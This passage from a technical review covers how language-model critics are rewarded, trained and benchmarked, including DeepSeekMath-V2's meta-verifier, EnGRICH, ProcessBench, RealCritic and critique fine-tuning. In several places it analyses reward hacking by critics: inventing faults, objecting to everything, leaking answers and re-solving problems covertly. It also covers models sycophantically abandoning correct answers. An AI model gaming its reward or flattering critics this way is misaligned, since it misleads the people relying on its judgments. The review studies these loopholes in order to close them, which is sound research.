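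The evidence for rewarding verdicts is stronger than the evidence for using two stages. When the developers skipped the first stage for the smaller model, final accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.6% on MATH and from 56.7% to 53.9% on AQuA, though the AQuA drop amounts to only about seven of the test's 254 questions. The critic trained without the first stage presumably also had half as much reinforcement learning.

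RefCritic used the same order, partly because generating revisions takes a lot of computation. Its revision reward is also stricter, because a critique earns it only by correctly identifying a wrong answer. Training on verdicts raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy after revision on AIME 2025 from 15.0% to 18.5%, and adding the revision reward raised it to 21.2%. Training on verdicts also helped a stronger solver that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, but adding the revision reward then brought a gain of 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and slight losses on AIME 2024 and a set of olympiad problems.

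### Penalising invented faults

A critic whose verdicts are all correct can still give flawed reasons for them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their critiques with human ones. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. When models solved maths problems, correct answers with flawed reasoning were very rare.

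Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to close this loophole for mathematical proofs. Their critic, which they call a verifier, lists a proof's faults and gives it a score *s*′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had scored the training proofs on the same scale, so the first version of the critic could learn from the distance to the expert's score *s*:

*R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

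Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it assumes what it is supposed to prove. A critic that misses this but claims that a perfectly good calculation is wrong can still give the proof 0 and earn the full reward. To prevent this, experts rated the critic's analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The new reward was

*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>.

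The first term checks that the critique has the required format, and *R*<sub>meta</sub> is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms are multiplied, a critique whose faults are all invented gets no reward, even if the critic scores the proof correctly. If the terms were added, the critic could still get the reward for the score.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, so part of the improvement may come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

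The meta-verifier checks only the faults the critic states. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the score term penalises missed faults, and it doesn't penalise all of them. A critic that finds only one of a proof's three fatal errors can give the proof 0 and still receive the full reward.

This division of labour helps in practice because checking a stated fault is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced all human labelling with automatic labels. They ran the critic many times on each new proof and gave the proof the lowest score from any analysis, provided that enough of the analyses with that score passed the meta-verifier. If no run found a legitimate fault, they gave the proof a 1. They report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments.

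### Two ways to cheat

The pencil problem shows why the three rewards need each other. Here are four critiques with invented rewards, two for the wrong solution, which ends in 31, and two for a right one, which ends in 33:

| Solution | Critique | Revision | Verdict | Real faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | "Wrong. 4 × 12 is not 46." | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 31 | "Wrong. 46 − 15 is not 31. The answer is 33." | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
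| 33 | "Right. Both steps are correct." | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 33 | "Wrong. Both steps contain mistakes." | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The second critique gets a higher revision reward than the honest one above it because it gives away the answer. The verdict reward doesn't penalize it, since it correctly calls the solution wrong. Only the reward for identifying real faults lowers its score, because the step it criticizes, 46 − 15 = 31, is correct.

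The fourth critique comes from a critic that objects to everything. The solver usually rechecks its work and keeps the right answer, so the critic loses only 0.1 of the revision reward. The verdict reward prevents this behavior as long as the training data includes enough right answers, because if every solution were wrong, a critic that always objected would always give the correct verdict.

None of the three rewards penalizes a critique that identifies the real error and then gives the answer, such as "4 × 12 is 48, so the answer is 33." This may be fine if the goal is a correct answer, but it rewards the critic for solving the problem. RefCritic filtered out critiques that risked revealing the solution before supervised fine-tuning, but its reinforcement learning reward does not penalize them.

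In CTRL, programs that the solver revised with the trained critic's help were less similar to the originals than programs it revised using its own critiques (an average similarity of 0.313 against 0.482). Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic recommends bigger structural changes when the program needs them. The critic may also be working out its own solution in some cases and describing it, which could also explain the lower similarity.

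### Training the critic and writer together

For essays and research reports, a judge model has to supply the reward. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, the judge reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision together. It rates each stage and whether the result still fits the instruction, then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.

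The critic and the writer were both Qwen3-8B, and the judge was gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. To compare rewards, the developers trained several critics and had the same writer revise the same drafts for WritingBench, a benchmark scored by another model. The drafts averaged 72.33.

| Feedback given to the writer | Score after revision |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 73.30 |
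| A critique of a different draft | 72.88 |
| gpt-oss-120B without critique training | 73.82 |
| Critic rewarded only for better revisions | 74.44 |
| Critic rewarded only for good critiques | 74.23 |
| Critic rewarded for the whole process | 75.11 |

The second row is a control that uses critiques the best critic wrote for other drafts. These helped less than no critique, so the improvement depends on feedback specific to the draft, not just on a second try.

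The developers then trained the writer to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts, and alternated between training the critic and the writer for three rounds. They alternated because a better writer makes different mistakes and can follow harder advice. The writer's first drafts scored 76.72 this way, compared with 75.96 when the critic was trained only once, on the original writer. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people preferred the alternating version's texts 36 times and the other version's 5 times. But most of the gain in score doesn't require a trained critic, since critiques from gpt-oss-120B without critic training raised the writer's score to 75.41.

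A critic also works best with the writer it was trained on. With critics that the developers had trained on smaller writers, Qwen3-8B scored 74.62 and 75.08, both below 75.96.

*ExecuCritic* (2026) applies joint training to code, where hidden unit tests provide an outside check. The critic and coder are small sets of parameters added to one frozen model. The critic trains on the coder's current programs, so its examples change as the coder's mistakes change, unlike RCO's fixed collection of critiques.

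### Turning human critiques into criteria

Human critiques offer another check on tasks without an answer key. Wang and colleagues reward a critic for making the same main points as a human critique. They measure the overlap with F1 because rewarding recall alone (the share of the human's points that the critic covers) encouraged cheating. A critic that lists ten objections, including the only two the human made, has a recall of 1.0 but an F1 of only 0.33.

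Few answers come with human critiques, so *EnGRICH* tries to get more out of them. It trains one model to turn a question and two answers into a list of points that a good critique should cover, using lists derived from human critiques. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critic's text. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of points with each mark, the score is

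*q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

If there are four points to match, a critique that matches two, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or about 0.57. Leaving out the last point instead of getting it wrong would raise the score to 0.67. The critic earns 1 + *λq* if it picks the right answer, where *q* is the score and *λ* sets its weight, and 0 if it picks the wrong answer, however good its points are.

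When all of the critic's attempts pick the wrong answer, GRPO has no successful attempt to compare with the failed ones. EnGRICH then shows the critic the list and the marks for one failed attempt, without revealing which answer is better, and lets it try again. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one.

The training data had 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a verdict. Training raised the average accuracy of a Qwen3-4B critic on seven tests of choosing between answers from 62.9% to 69.2%. Rewarding only the verdict gave 65.9%, and Wang and colleagues' method gave 66.3%. With the larger Gemma 3 12B, removing *q* from the reward raised the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%.

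The formula counts mistakes only on the listed points, so a critic could add five false objections about something else and keep the same score. EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those from the other methods, which suggests that the critic didn't learn to pad them. A longer training run might change that, and checking every stated fault, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does, would be a sensible addition.

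## Measuring whether a critic is any good

Developers can evaluate a critic with most of the quantities they can use to reward it during training, but the same loopholes remain. They commonly use five measurements, each of which misses something.

| Measurement | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | Answers that the critic rightly calls correct or flawed | Whether the critic found the actual fault |
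| Location of the first error | Flawed answers in which the critic names the right step | Whether its explanation is true |
| Correction accuracy | Right final answers after a critique | Whether the critique produced them |
| Rate of hallucinated problems | Reported faults that don't exist | Real faults that the critic left out |
| Human preference | Comparisons in which a person prefers the critique | Mistakes that the person can't spot |

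### Verdicts and the harmonic mean

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 maths solutions from twelve models, and experts found an error in 2,221 of them (65%). A critic that called every solution wrong would therefore be right 65% of the time. Its F1 score, the usual measure, would be even higher, at 79%, because F1 combines the share of solutions called wrong that really are wrong (65%) with the share of wrong solutions that the critic catches (100%).

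To avoid this, Zheng and colleagues measure accuracy on flawed solutions (*a*<sub>f</sub>) and on correct ones (*a*<sub>c</sub>) separately, then take the harmonic mean:

score = 2 × *a*<sub>f</sub> × *a*<sub>c</sub> / (*a*<sub>f</sub> + *a*<sub>c</sub>)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a critic can't make up for failing on one kind of solution by doing well on the other.

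| Critic | Accuracy on flawed answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| Judges with some skill | 80% | 60% | 70 | 68.6 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 50 | 0 |

The 100% in the first row applies only if the verdict is all that counts. On ProcessBench, a critic gets credit on a flawed solution only if it also names the first wrong step.

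Real critics can come very close to the last row. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on olympiad solutions written by much stronger models. Its ordinary average was 49.4 and its harmonic mean was 2.5, which together imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and located the error in about 1% of the flawed ones.

Developers also need to know whether a solution really contains an error, and on hard problems the final answer is a poor guide to this. Zheng and colleagues' experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right final answer, and in 51.8% of such solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. A developer who treated every solution with the right final answer as correct would penalise a critic for finding real errors.

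### Naming the wrong step

A critic can reach the right verdict without finding the flaw, and Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on AI oversight has measured only the verdict. Requiring the critic to locate the error is a stricter test. ProcessBench tests whether the critic can find the first error, because the steps after it are hard to label. In the pencil problem, for example, 46 − 15 = 31 is correct arithmetic on a wrong total, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that step is wrong.

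Even experts can disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues consulted up to five experts on each solution, kept it only if three agreed, and discarded about 30%. The discarded solutions probably included many of the hardest, so the benchmark is likely easier than the work it is meant to represent.

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, scored the same critics at three levels of strictness. These are the F1 scores of gpt-oss-120b without access to the right answers:

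| Test set | Exact step | Within one step | Only that an error exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 80.3 | 86.6 | 94.2 |
| OPV-Bench | 64.1 | 69.3 | 75.4 |

On ProcessBench, nearly half of the gap between the first and last columns disappears when the critic is allowed to be off by one step. Some of those near misses may be disagreements about where an error begins. Wu and colleagues calculate F1 from precision and recall on correct solutions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with Zheng and colleagues' harmonic means.

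A critic can also point to the right step and explain the error wrongly. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) therefore uses a model to check whether a critic's reason and location agree with an expert's. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when the reason and location also had to match, so by this standard about a quarter of its correct rejections misidentified the error.

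### Correction and the re-solving problem

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with SCRIT, evaluates a critique by the correction it leads to. For the paper, graduate students examined critiques by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Of these critiques, 81.3% had the right verdict, but nearly a third of those (26.0% of the total) contained poor analysis.

In one test, a critic reads a question and another model's solution, then writes a critique followed by a corrected solution. The critic gets credit if the corrected solution has the right final answer. The 2,093 supplied solutions cover eight sets of maths, science and general reasoning questions. About half are right, so a critic that approved everything would score about 50%.

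The problem with this test is that the critic can ignore the supplied solution and solve the question itself. It could calculate 33 pencils and then write a critique to fit. Tang and colleagues knew about this shortcut, so they tuned the prompt to discourage it and had people check 100 critiques, 98% of which followed the required procedure. That check can catch a model that openly solves the problem first, but not one that does so without showing it.

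The results contain a better check, because Tang and colleagues also had each model answer the questions directly:

| Model | Answering directly | Critiquing and correcting a supplied solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6% | 58.7% | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% | −6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% | −3.5 |
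| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% | +6.3 |

All six models beat the 50% baseline that Tang and colleagues use, but four of them did better without the supplied solution. Even o1-mini's advantage with the solution may be inflated. When answering directly, it got only 20.1% on one set of college maths questions, while the other models got at least 40%, which suggests that something other than ability, perhaps formatting, lowered its score.

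A cleaner experiment would give the critiques to a separate solver, which stays the same for every critic, and vary what it receives. Here are invented results for 100 wrong solutions:

| What the solver gets with the wrong solution | Solutions corrected |
|---|---|
| Only a request to try again | 30 |
| A critique of some other solution | 29 |
| The real critique, with any final answer deleted | 38 |
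| The real critique | 45 |

The correction accuracy is 45%, but the solver would have fixed 30 of these solutions anyway. Of the other 15, about 7 depended on the critic revealing the answer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* used a control like the one in the second row to evaluate essay critiques, and it would be just as useful in maths. Choosing a solver that rarely solves the problems alone also helps, as long as it can follow advice.

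### Answers repaired and answers abandoned

Criticism can also make a solver give up a right answer, and a single accuracy figure hides this. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, sort each answer into one of four outcomes:

| | Right after criticism | Wrong after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Kept ("robustness") | Abandoned ("sycophancy") |
| **Wrong before** | Repaired ("correction") | Still wrong ("boundary") |

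When Qwen3-Max answered questions from TRQA, a biomedical benchmark, its accuracy fell from 51.16% to 48.84% after criticism. It corrected wrong answers on 4.65% of the questions and abandoned right answers on 6.98%. The paper's introduction describes the 6.98% as a share of the initially right answers, but the totals add up only if it is a share of all questions. The model therefore abandoned 13.6% of its initially right answers. The percentages fit a test of 172 questions, with 8 answers corrected and 12 abandoned, so the net loss of 4 answers could easily be chance.

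The criticism in this experiment consisted of stock messages that challenged the answer, asked for a check or expressed approval. These messages contained no information about the question, so the results measure how steady a solver is, not how good a critic is. The same four counts would measure a critic's quality if the solver received real critiques.

Xu and colleagues also used the four outcomes as a training reward, giving 1 for a repair, 0.6 for keeping a right answer, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, repairs rose from 2.78% to 8.11% of questions on average across three science benchmarks, and abandoned answers fell from 2.68% to 1.68%. The full system adds another model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks a final answer. This raised repairs to 13.54% but also raised abandoned answers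 to 4.58%, higher than before training. Because the extra model can work on the question again, some of its repairs may be fresh solutions too.

### Invented faults and what people prefer

The simplest measure of hallucinated problems is how often a critic objects to correct answers. That rate means little without the share of flawed answers the critic catches. *RPCBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 400 pairs of recommendation requests, with a false premise in one request of each pair. The models objected to 0.55% of the sound requests but noticed only 49.45% of the false premises.

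Flawed answers are harder to score, because a critique can name the real error and invent two more. For its evaluation, *EnGRICH* had GPT-5.5 turn human feedback into a list of points and match the critique's claims to them one to one. If *M* is the amount matched, *a* the number of claims in the critique and *h* the number of human points, then

F1 = 2*M* / (*a* + *h*).

A critique with six claims that matches three of four human points scores 0.6, and adding four invented claims would lower that to 0.43. This penalty closes the loophole in EnGRICH's training reward, which ignores objections that aren't on the list. However, adding four true objections that the human had overlooked would lower the score by the same amount, so the measure is unreliable for critics that find more than people do.

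One way to evaluate a critic is to have people check every claim it makes, although CriticGPT's raters agreed less about fake problems than about known bugs. People's overall preferences between critiques are even harder to interpret, but they help show which critiques people want to read.

### What an alarm means when most answers are right

ProcessBench and RealCritic contain at least as many flawed answers as correct ones, or close to it. In ordinary use, perhaps only one answer in twenty is flawed. If *p* is the share of flawed answers, *r* the share of those that the critic flags and *f* the share of correct answers that it also flags, then the chance that an alarm is real is

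*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For the critic with accuracies of 80% and 60%, *r* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.4. This is what happens with 1,000 answers:

| | 50% of answers flawed | 5% of answers flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 500 | 50 |
| Real alarms | 400 | 40 |
| False alarms | 200 | 380 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 67% | 9.5% |

The critic is equally skilled in both columns and would score 68.6 in each. But in the second, a person has to check more than ten flagged answers to find one that is flawed.

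The effect is large for real models too. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) measured how well models spot unsuitable citations. The first two rows below show its results for hard errors and false alarms, and the other rows are derived from these two.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard errors caught | 82.7% | 54.0% |
| Sound citations flagged | 11.9% | 5.4% |
| Harmonic mean | 85.3 | 68.8 |
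| Real alarms if 50% are flawed | 87% | 91% |
| Real alarms if 5% are flawed | 27% | 34% |

Gemini has a much higher harmonic mean, but the errors Claude flags are more likely to be real. Which critic is better depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much work it takes to check a false alarm.

OpenAI made that comparison explicit for its deployed code reviewer. In their account from December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues say they want comments that maximise

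P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose an uncaught bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is worth making only if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If 67% of comments are right, each saves about 32 minutes on average. If only 9.5% are right, each wastes about 8 minutes on average, even though the critic finds 80% of the bugs.

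This is why the reviewer favours avoiding false alarms over catching every problem. Even a correct review comment can have negative value. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. Teams can adjust the balance through written instructions.

Data from real use partly supports the choice. More than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. About half of the comments led programmers to change their code, though the share was slightly lower (46%) when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written the whole change. But people can react only to comments they see, so these figures don't measure missed bugs. OpenAI estimated those separately, using issues that people had already identified. That test doesn't show whether any new problems the reviewer reports are real.

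### Which benchmarks still separate strong models

ProcessBench no longer separates strong models by how well they detect whether a solution contains an error. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that most reasoning models had F1 scores above 90 on this. The full task, which also requires locating the error, leaves more room for improvement but ranks strong models poorly. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 on it and o1-mini scored 87.9, yet the much newer GPT-5 scored only 84.6 in the tests of FARE, so differences of a few points may come from prompts or disputed labels. The benchmark remains useful for weaker specialised models, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses it to compare process reward models.

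Hard2Verify is a harder successor, with 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. GPT-5 scored 69.7 for locating the first error and 89.5 for judging whole solutions, so the second task may not distinguish newer models for long. Changing the prompt also affects scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for locating the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8 when it had to label every step instead of naming only the first wrong one.

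Newer models do very well when they have a list of criteria to check. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a verifier running on GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 of 0.96 when deciding whether AI agents' work met about 2,600 stated criteria. With the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, it reached 0.91 at less than a thirtieth of the cost. Scores this high leave little room for such a test to distinguish the best critics.

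Finding a fault without a list is much harder. In *CatchBench* (2026), models had to name the step that caused an agent's run to fail. GPT-5.5 got 45% right, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also missed about half. The benchmark is far from solved, but it can't rank its best models because GPT-5.5's lead over the next three is within the margin of error. AdvancedMathBench has a similar limit. When reasons counted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 65.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 64.9, effectively a tie, though both were well ahead of gpt-oss-120b at 47.9.

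In code review, the choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of model. The best three models in *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) had F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.55, and around 60% of their comments were right. On the benchmark used by *OpenCodeReview* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code found 23–29% of the known problems when running Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, but only 7–8% of its comments matched one. The paper's own tool found fewer problems (12–20%), but more of its comments matched one (25–38%). This benchmark counts a comment as wrong if it matches none of 1,505 reference comments, so some of the comments counted as wrong may describe real bugs that the reference comments missed.

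For problems too hard for people to label, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) replaces the answer key with critics. An answer passes if no critic can produce a fault that survives checking within a fixed budget. People judge only specific claims, such as whether 4 × 12 is 48, rather than whole solutions. The result depends on how good the critics are, so an answer that passes now may later fail against stronger critics.

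## Training a solver on critiques instead of answers

The critics described so far wrote critiques for a person, another model or themselves to use. Critique fine-tuning (CFT) also trains a model to write critiques, but nobody uses them afterwards. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, January 2025) proposed the method as a replacement for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct answers.

SFT on maths solutions had clearly helped older base models, but newer ones, such as Qwen2.5, had already been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of text chosen for reasoning. Training these models on more solutions brought little benefit, and careless solutions made them worse. Wang, Yue and Chen responded by training on critiques instead, reasoning that people learn by analysing and correcting answers as well as by copying them. This analogy is not evidence about language models, but the method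 is easy to test.

### The objective

Training reduces a quantity called the loss. For ordinary SFT, with a question *x* and an answer *y* to imitate, the loss is

*L*<sub>SFT</sub> = −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*).

For CFT, with a supplied answer *ŷ* that may be wrong and a teacher's critique *c*, it is

*L*<sub>CFT</sub> = −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*c* | *x*, *ŷ*).

This is the same objective that developers use to train a critic by imitation.

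Both losses add up over the tokens of the target text. Suppose the critique of the pencil problem reads "4 × 12 is 48", and the model gives "48" a probability of 25% at that point. The token adds −log 0.25 ≈ 1.39 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 90%, it adds only 0.11. Tokens in the input add nothing, although the model reads them. Here is how three ways of training treat the pencil record:

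| Text | SFT on the supplied answer | SFT on a teacher's answer | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A box holds 12 pencils…" | Input | Input | Input |
| "4 × 12 = 46. 46 − 15 = 31." | **Loss** | Absent | Input |
| "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 15 = 33." | Absent | **Loss** | Absent |
| "Step 1 is wrong: 4 × 12 is 48, not 46… The correct answer is 33." | Absent | Absent | **Loss** |

SFT on the supplied answer trains the model to write "4 × 12 = 46". CFT shows the model the same mistake but trains it only on the critique. The critique often contains much of a correct solution, as it does here, so the model still learns from correct working.

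At test time, the model is given a question without a supplied answer or critique, and is prompted to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. On their project page, Wang, Yue and Chen give the example of a bucket that starts with two gallons of milk and loses a third of its contents on each of three miles. The trained model multiplies by 2/3 three times and answers 16/27 of a gallon, much as a model trained on solutions would. This depends on the base model already being able to follow a question with a solution, since nothing in the critique data has that form.

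### The critiques and the three baselines

The questions came from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational and quiz websites. About 65% of it is maths, 10% business, 8% physics and 4% chemistry. Language models extracted and tidied the answers, and nobody verified them.

Wang, Yue and Chen sampled 50,000 of these question-and-answer pairs and had GPT-4o critique each answer. They prompted it to act as a science expert, explain briefly whether a student's answer was correct, and end with "right" or "wrong". One answer included the claim that mitosis, ordinary cell division, helps to produce eggs and sperm. GPT-4o replied that meiosis produces them instead, approved the rest of the answer and concluded "wrong".

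This recipe is much simpler than SCRIT's. GPT-4o had no reference solution to compare the answer with, and no later step checked its corrections. It judged about 56% of the answers correct, but the paper elsewhere describes more than half of the raw answers as wrong. Both figures can be right only if GPT-4o accepted many wrong answers.

For comparison, the team built three SFT sets of the same size:

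| Training set | Questions | Target text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw SFT | 50,000 sampled from WebInstruct | WebInstruct's own answers |
| Verified SFT | 50,000 whose answers GPT-4o judged correct | WebInstruct's own answers |
| GPT-4o SFT | The same as raw SFT | GPT-4o's answers |
| CFT | The same as raw SFT | GPT-4o's critiques of WebInstruct's answers |

GPT-4o SFT is the most informative baseline because it uses the same questions and teacher as CFT. Verified SFT probably contains easier questions, since it includes only those whose unverified answers looked right.

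Every model trained for one pass through its data in batches of 512, or about 98 steps. The learning rate rose to 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> over the first tenth of training and then declined. The team kept the checkpoint that scored best on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from the MATH test set, so the MATH scores are slightly inflated for every method. All the models also used the same learning rate, and SFT might have done better with a different one.

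### Results on three base models

The scores below are averages over six maths benchmarks: MATH, Minerva-Math, GSM8K, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. All three base models have 7 billion parameters.

| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Raw SFT | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Verified SFT | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o SFT | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
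| CFT | **27.5** | **48.6** | **57.1** |

CFT beat the best SFT baseline by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy levelled off quickly, by about step 30, after some 15,000 critiques.

The gap between CFT and SFT is largest on Qwen2.5-7B, partly because SFT worked so badly there. Raw SFT nearly halved the model's average score, SFT on GPT-4o's answers lowered it slightly, and the best SFT baseline raised it by less than a point. CFT's 11.2-point gain over the original model is still impressive, but a developer who saw no benefit from SFT would normally change the SFT recipe before giving up on it.

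GPT-4o SFT worked well with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so this is the more demanding comparison. CFT led by 16.6 points on Minerva-Math (42.3% against 25.7%) and 7.0 on MATH, but only 0.9 on GSM8K. Leaving out Minerva-Math would reduce its average lead from 6.7 to 4.0 points. Its leads on the two small competition sets were only one question out of 30 on AIME and two out of 40 on AMC, which could easily be luck.

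Wang, Yue and Chen also compared their best model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers trained from the same base model on 2.5 million examples. On a wider set of seven benchmarks, the CFT model averaged 48.1 and the Instruct model 44.6, although CFT used a fiftieth as many examples. About 80% of that lead comes from the three benchmarks that test science or theorems (GPQA, TheoremQA and MMLU-Pro). On MATH, the Instruct model was ahead, 83.6% to 80.2%. WebInstruct includes physics, chemistry and business questions, while the larger dataset was for maths, so some of CFT's advantage probably comes from the range of questions rather than the critiques.

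Training on only 4,000 critiques improved a larger, already instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 49.5% to 52.5% on GPQA, from 44.6% to 48.1% on TheoremQA and from 72.5% to 77.5% on AMC 2023. The base models gained more, but they were trained on a larger dataset.

### Changing the recipe

Wang, Yue and Chen then varied parts of the method, always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The standard CFT model averages 56.0 in these comparisons instead of 57.1. Almost all of the difference comes from Minerva-Math, where it scores 36.8% instead of 42.3%, so CFT's best benchmark also seems to be its least stable.

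| Change to the recipe | Average |
|---|---|
| Standard CFT | 56.0 |
| The model's own answers in place of WebInstruct's | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as the teacher | 51.5 |
| Questions and answers from MetaMathQA | 52.8 |
| Questions and answers from NuminaMath | 52.8 |

The source of the flawed answers made little difference. When the base model wrote the answers for GPT-4o to critique, the average fell by 1.5 points. A developer with questions but no answers could therefore use the method.

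The choice of teacher mattered more. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the average fell by 4.5 points to 51.5. That is still far above the 40.4 of verified SFT, the comparison emphasized in the paper, but only about a point above the strongest baseline, SFT on GPT-4o answers, which reached 50.4. A fair comparison would be with SFT on answers written by GPT-4o-mini, which isn't among the baselines.

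The tests on other training datasets have a similar weakness. CFT beat SFT by 15.3 points on MetaMathQA and 5.5 on NuminaMath, but the SFT models trained on the datasets' existing answers, so only CFT benefited from GPT-4o's knowledge. Nearly 80% of the NuminaMath gain also comes from the two small competition sets, where CFT solved four more questions on AIME and five more on AMC. On the other four benchmarks, its lead averages less than 2 points.

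Length is another possible explanation, because a longer target gives the model more tokens to learn from. Wang, Yue and Chen controlled for this with shorter critiques, and CFT still did better than SFT. They also found that mixing ordinary SFT data with the critiques lowered accuracy. This is inconvenient for most developers, who already have large collections of solutions and would want to use both.

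### Errors in the critiques

CFT produced these results despite errors in its training data. The team examined 50 randomly chosen GPT-4o critiques and found errors in about 20%. Some marked correct steps as wrong, some missed serious mistakes, and others explained the mathematics imprecisely. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. At 20%, roughly 10,000 of the 50,000 critiques would be faulty.

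One of the published examples shows how hard such a check is. A solution gave the roots of 43*x*²/5 + 5*x* + 28/5 as (−5 ± *i*√4191)/86, and GPT-4o approved it after inventing a calculation to justify the last step. The correct roots are (−25 ± *i*√4191)/86. The paper's correction, (−25 ± 5*i*√213)/86, is also wrong because it repeats an arithmetic mistake from the solution, which took 4 × 43/5 × 28/5 to be 238 when it is 192.64. If the people checking the critiques missed an error in an example they chose to publish, they may have missed others, and 20% may be too low.

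In another example, GPT-4o marked a sound explanation "wrong" although it agreed with the reasoning and asked only for more clarity. Such errors would make a critic annoying to use, but they may do less harm in CFT, where the text of the critique is still good mathematics and nobody reads the verdict. This could be one reason noisy critiques work as well as they do. Accuracy still seems to matter, though, since results were better with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o-mini.

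### Self-critique doesn't help

Wang, Yue and Chen had a model trained on 50,000 critiques check its own work in two ways. In the first, the model solved a problem, critiqued the solution and corrected it in a single response. In the second, it critiqued its solution separately and started again if it found a fault, for up to eight attempts.

Both self-critique methods made results worse. Answering directly gave 80.2% on MATH, while the best result with self-critique was 77.9%. Part of this gap comes from randomness in the choice of words, which lowers accuracy by itself but is needed to keep the model from writing the same solution on every attempt. At equal levels of randomness, self-critique lowered accuracy on MATH by 0.6 to 1.7 points.

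The model's critiques of its own answers were inconsistent. One problem was to count the ways to pair one of four coloured bowls with one of four coloured glasses. In one attempt, the model wrongly assumed that the colours must match, answered 1, and approved that answer in its critique. In another, it correctly answered 16 but rejected the answer in its critique. Even when it found a real error, it often failed to fix it or introduced a new one.

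This fits the evidence that models notice inserted errors, or other models' errors, more readily than their own. The standard dataset contains critiques of other models' answers. It would have been natural to test self-critique in the version trained on critiques of the base model's own answers.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Wang, Yue and Chen also compared CFT with SimpleRL, an open project that trained the same base model by reinforcement learning on about 8,000 problems. One version, SimpleRL-Zero, used only reinforcement learning, while the other was trained on another model's solutions before reinforcement learning.

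| | SimpleRL-Zero | SimpleRL | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (GPU-hours) | 1,152 | 1,152 | 8 |
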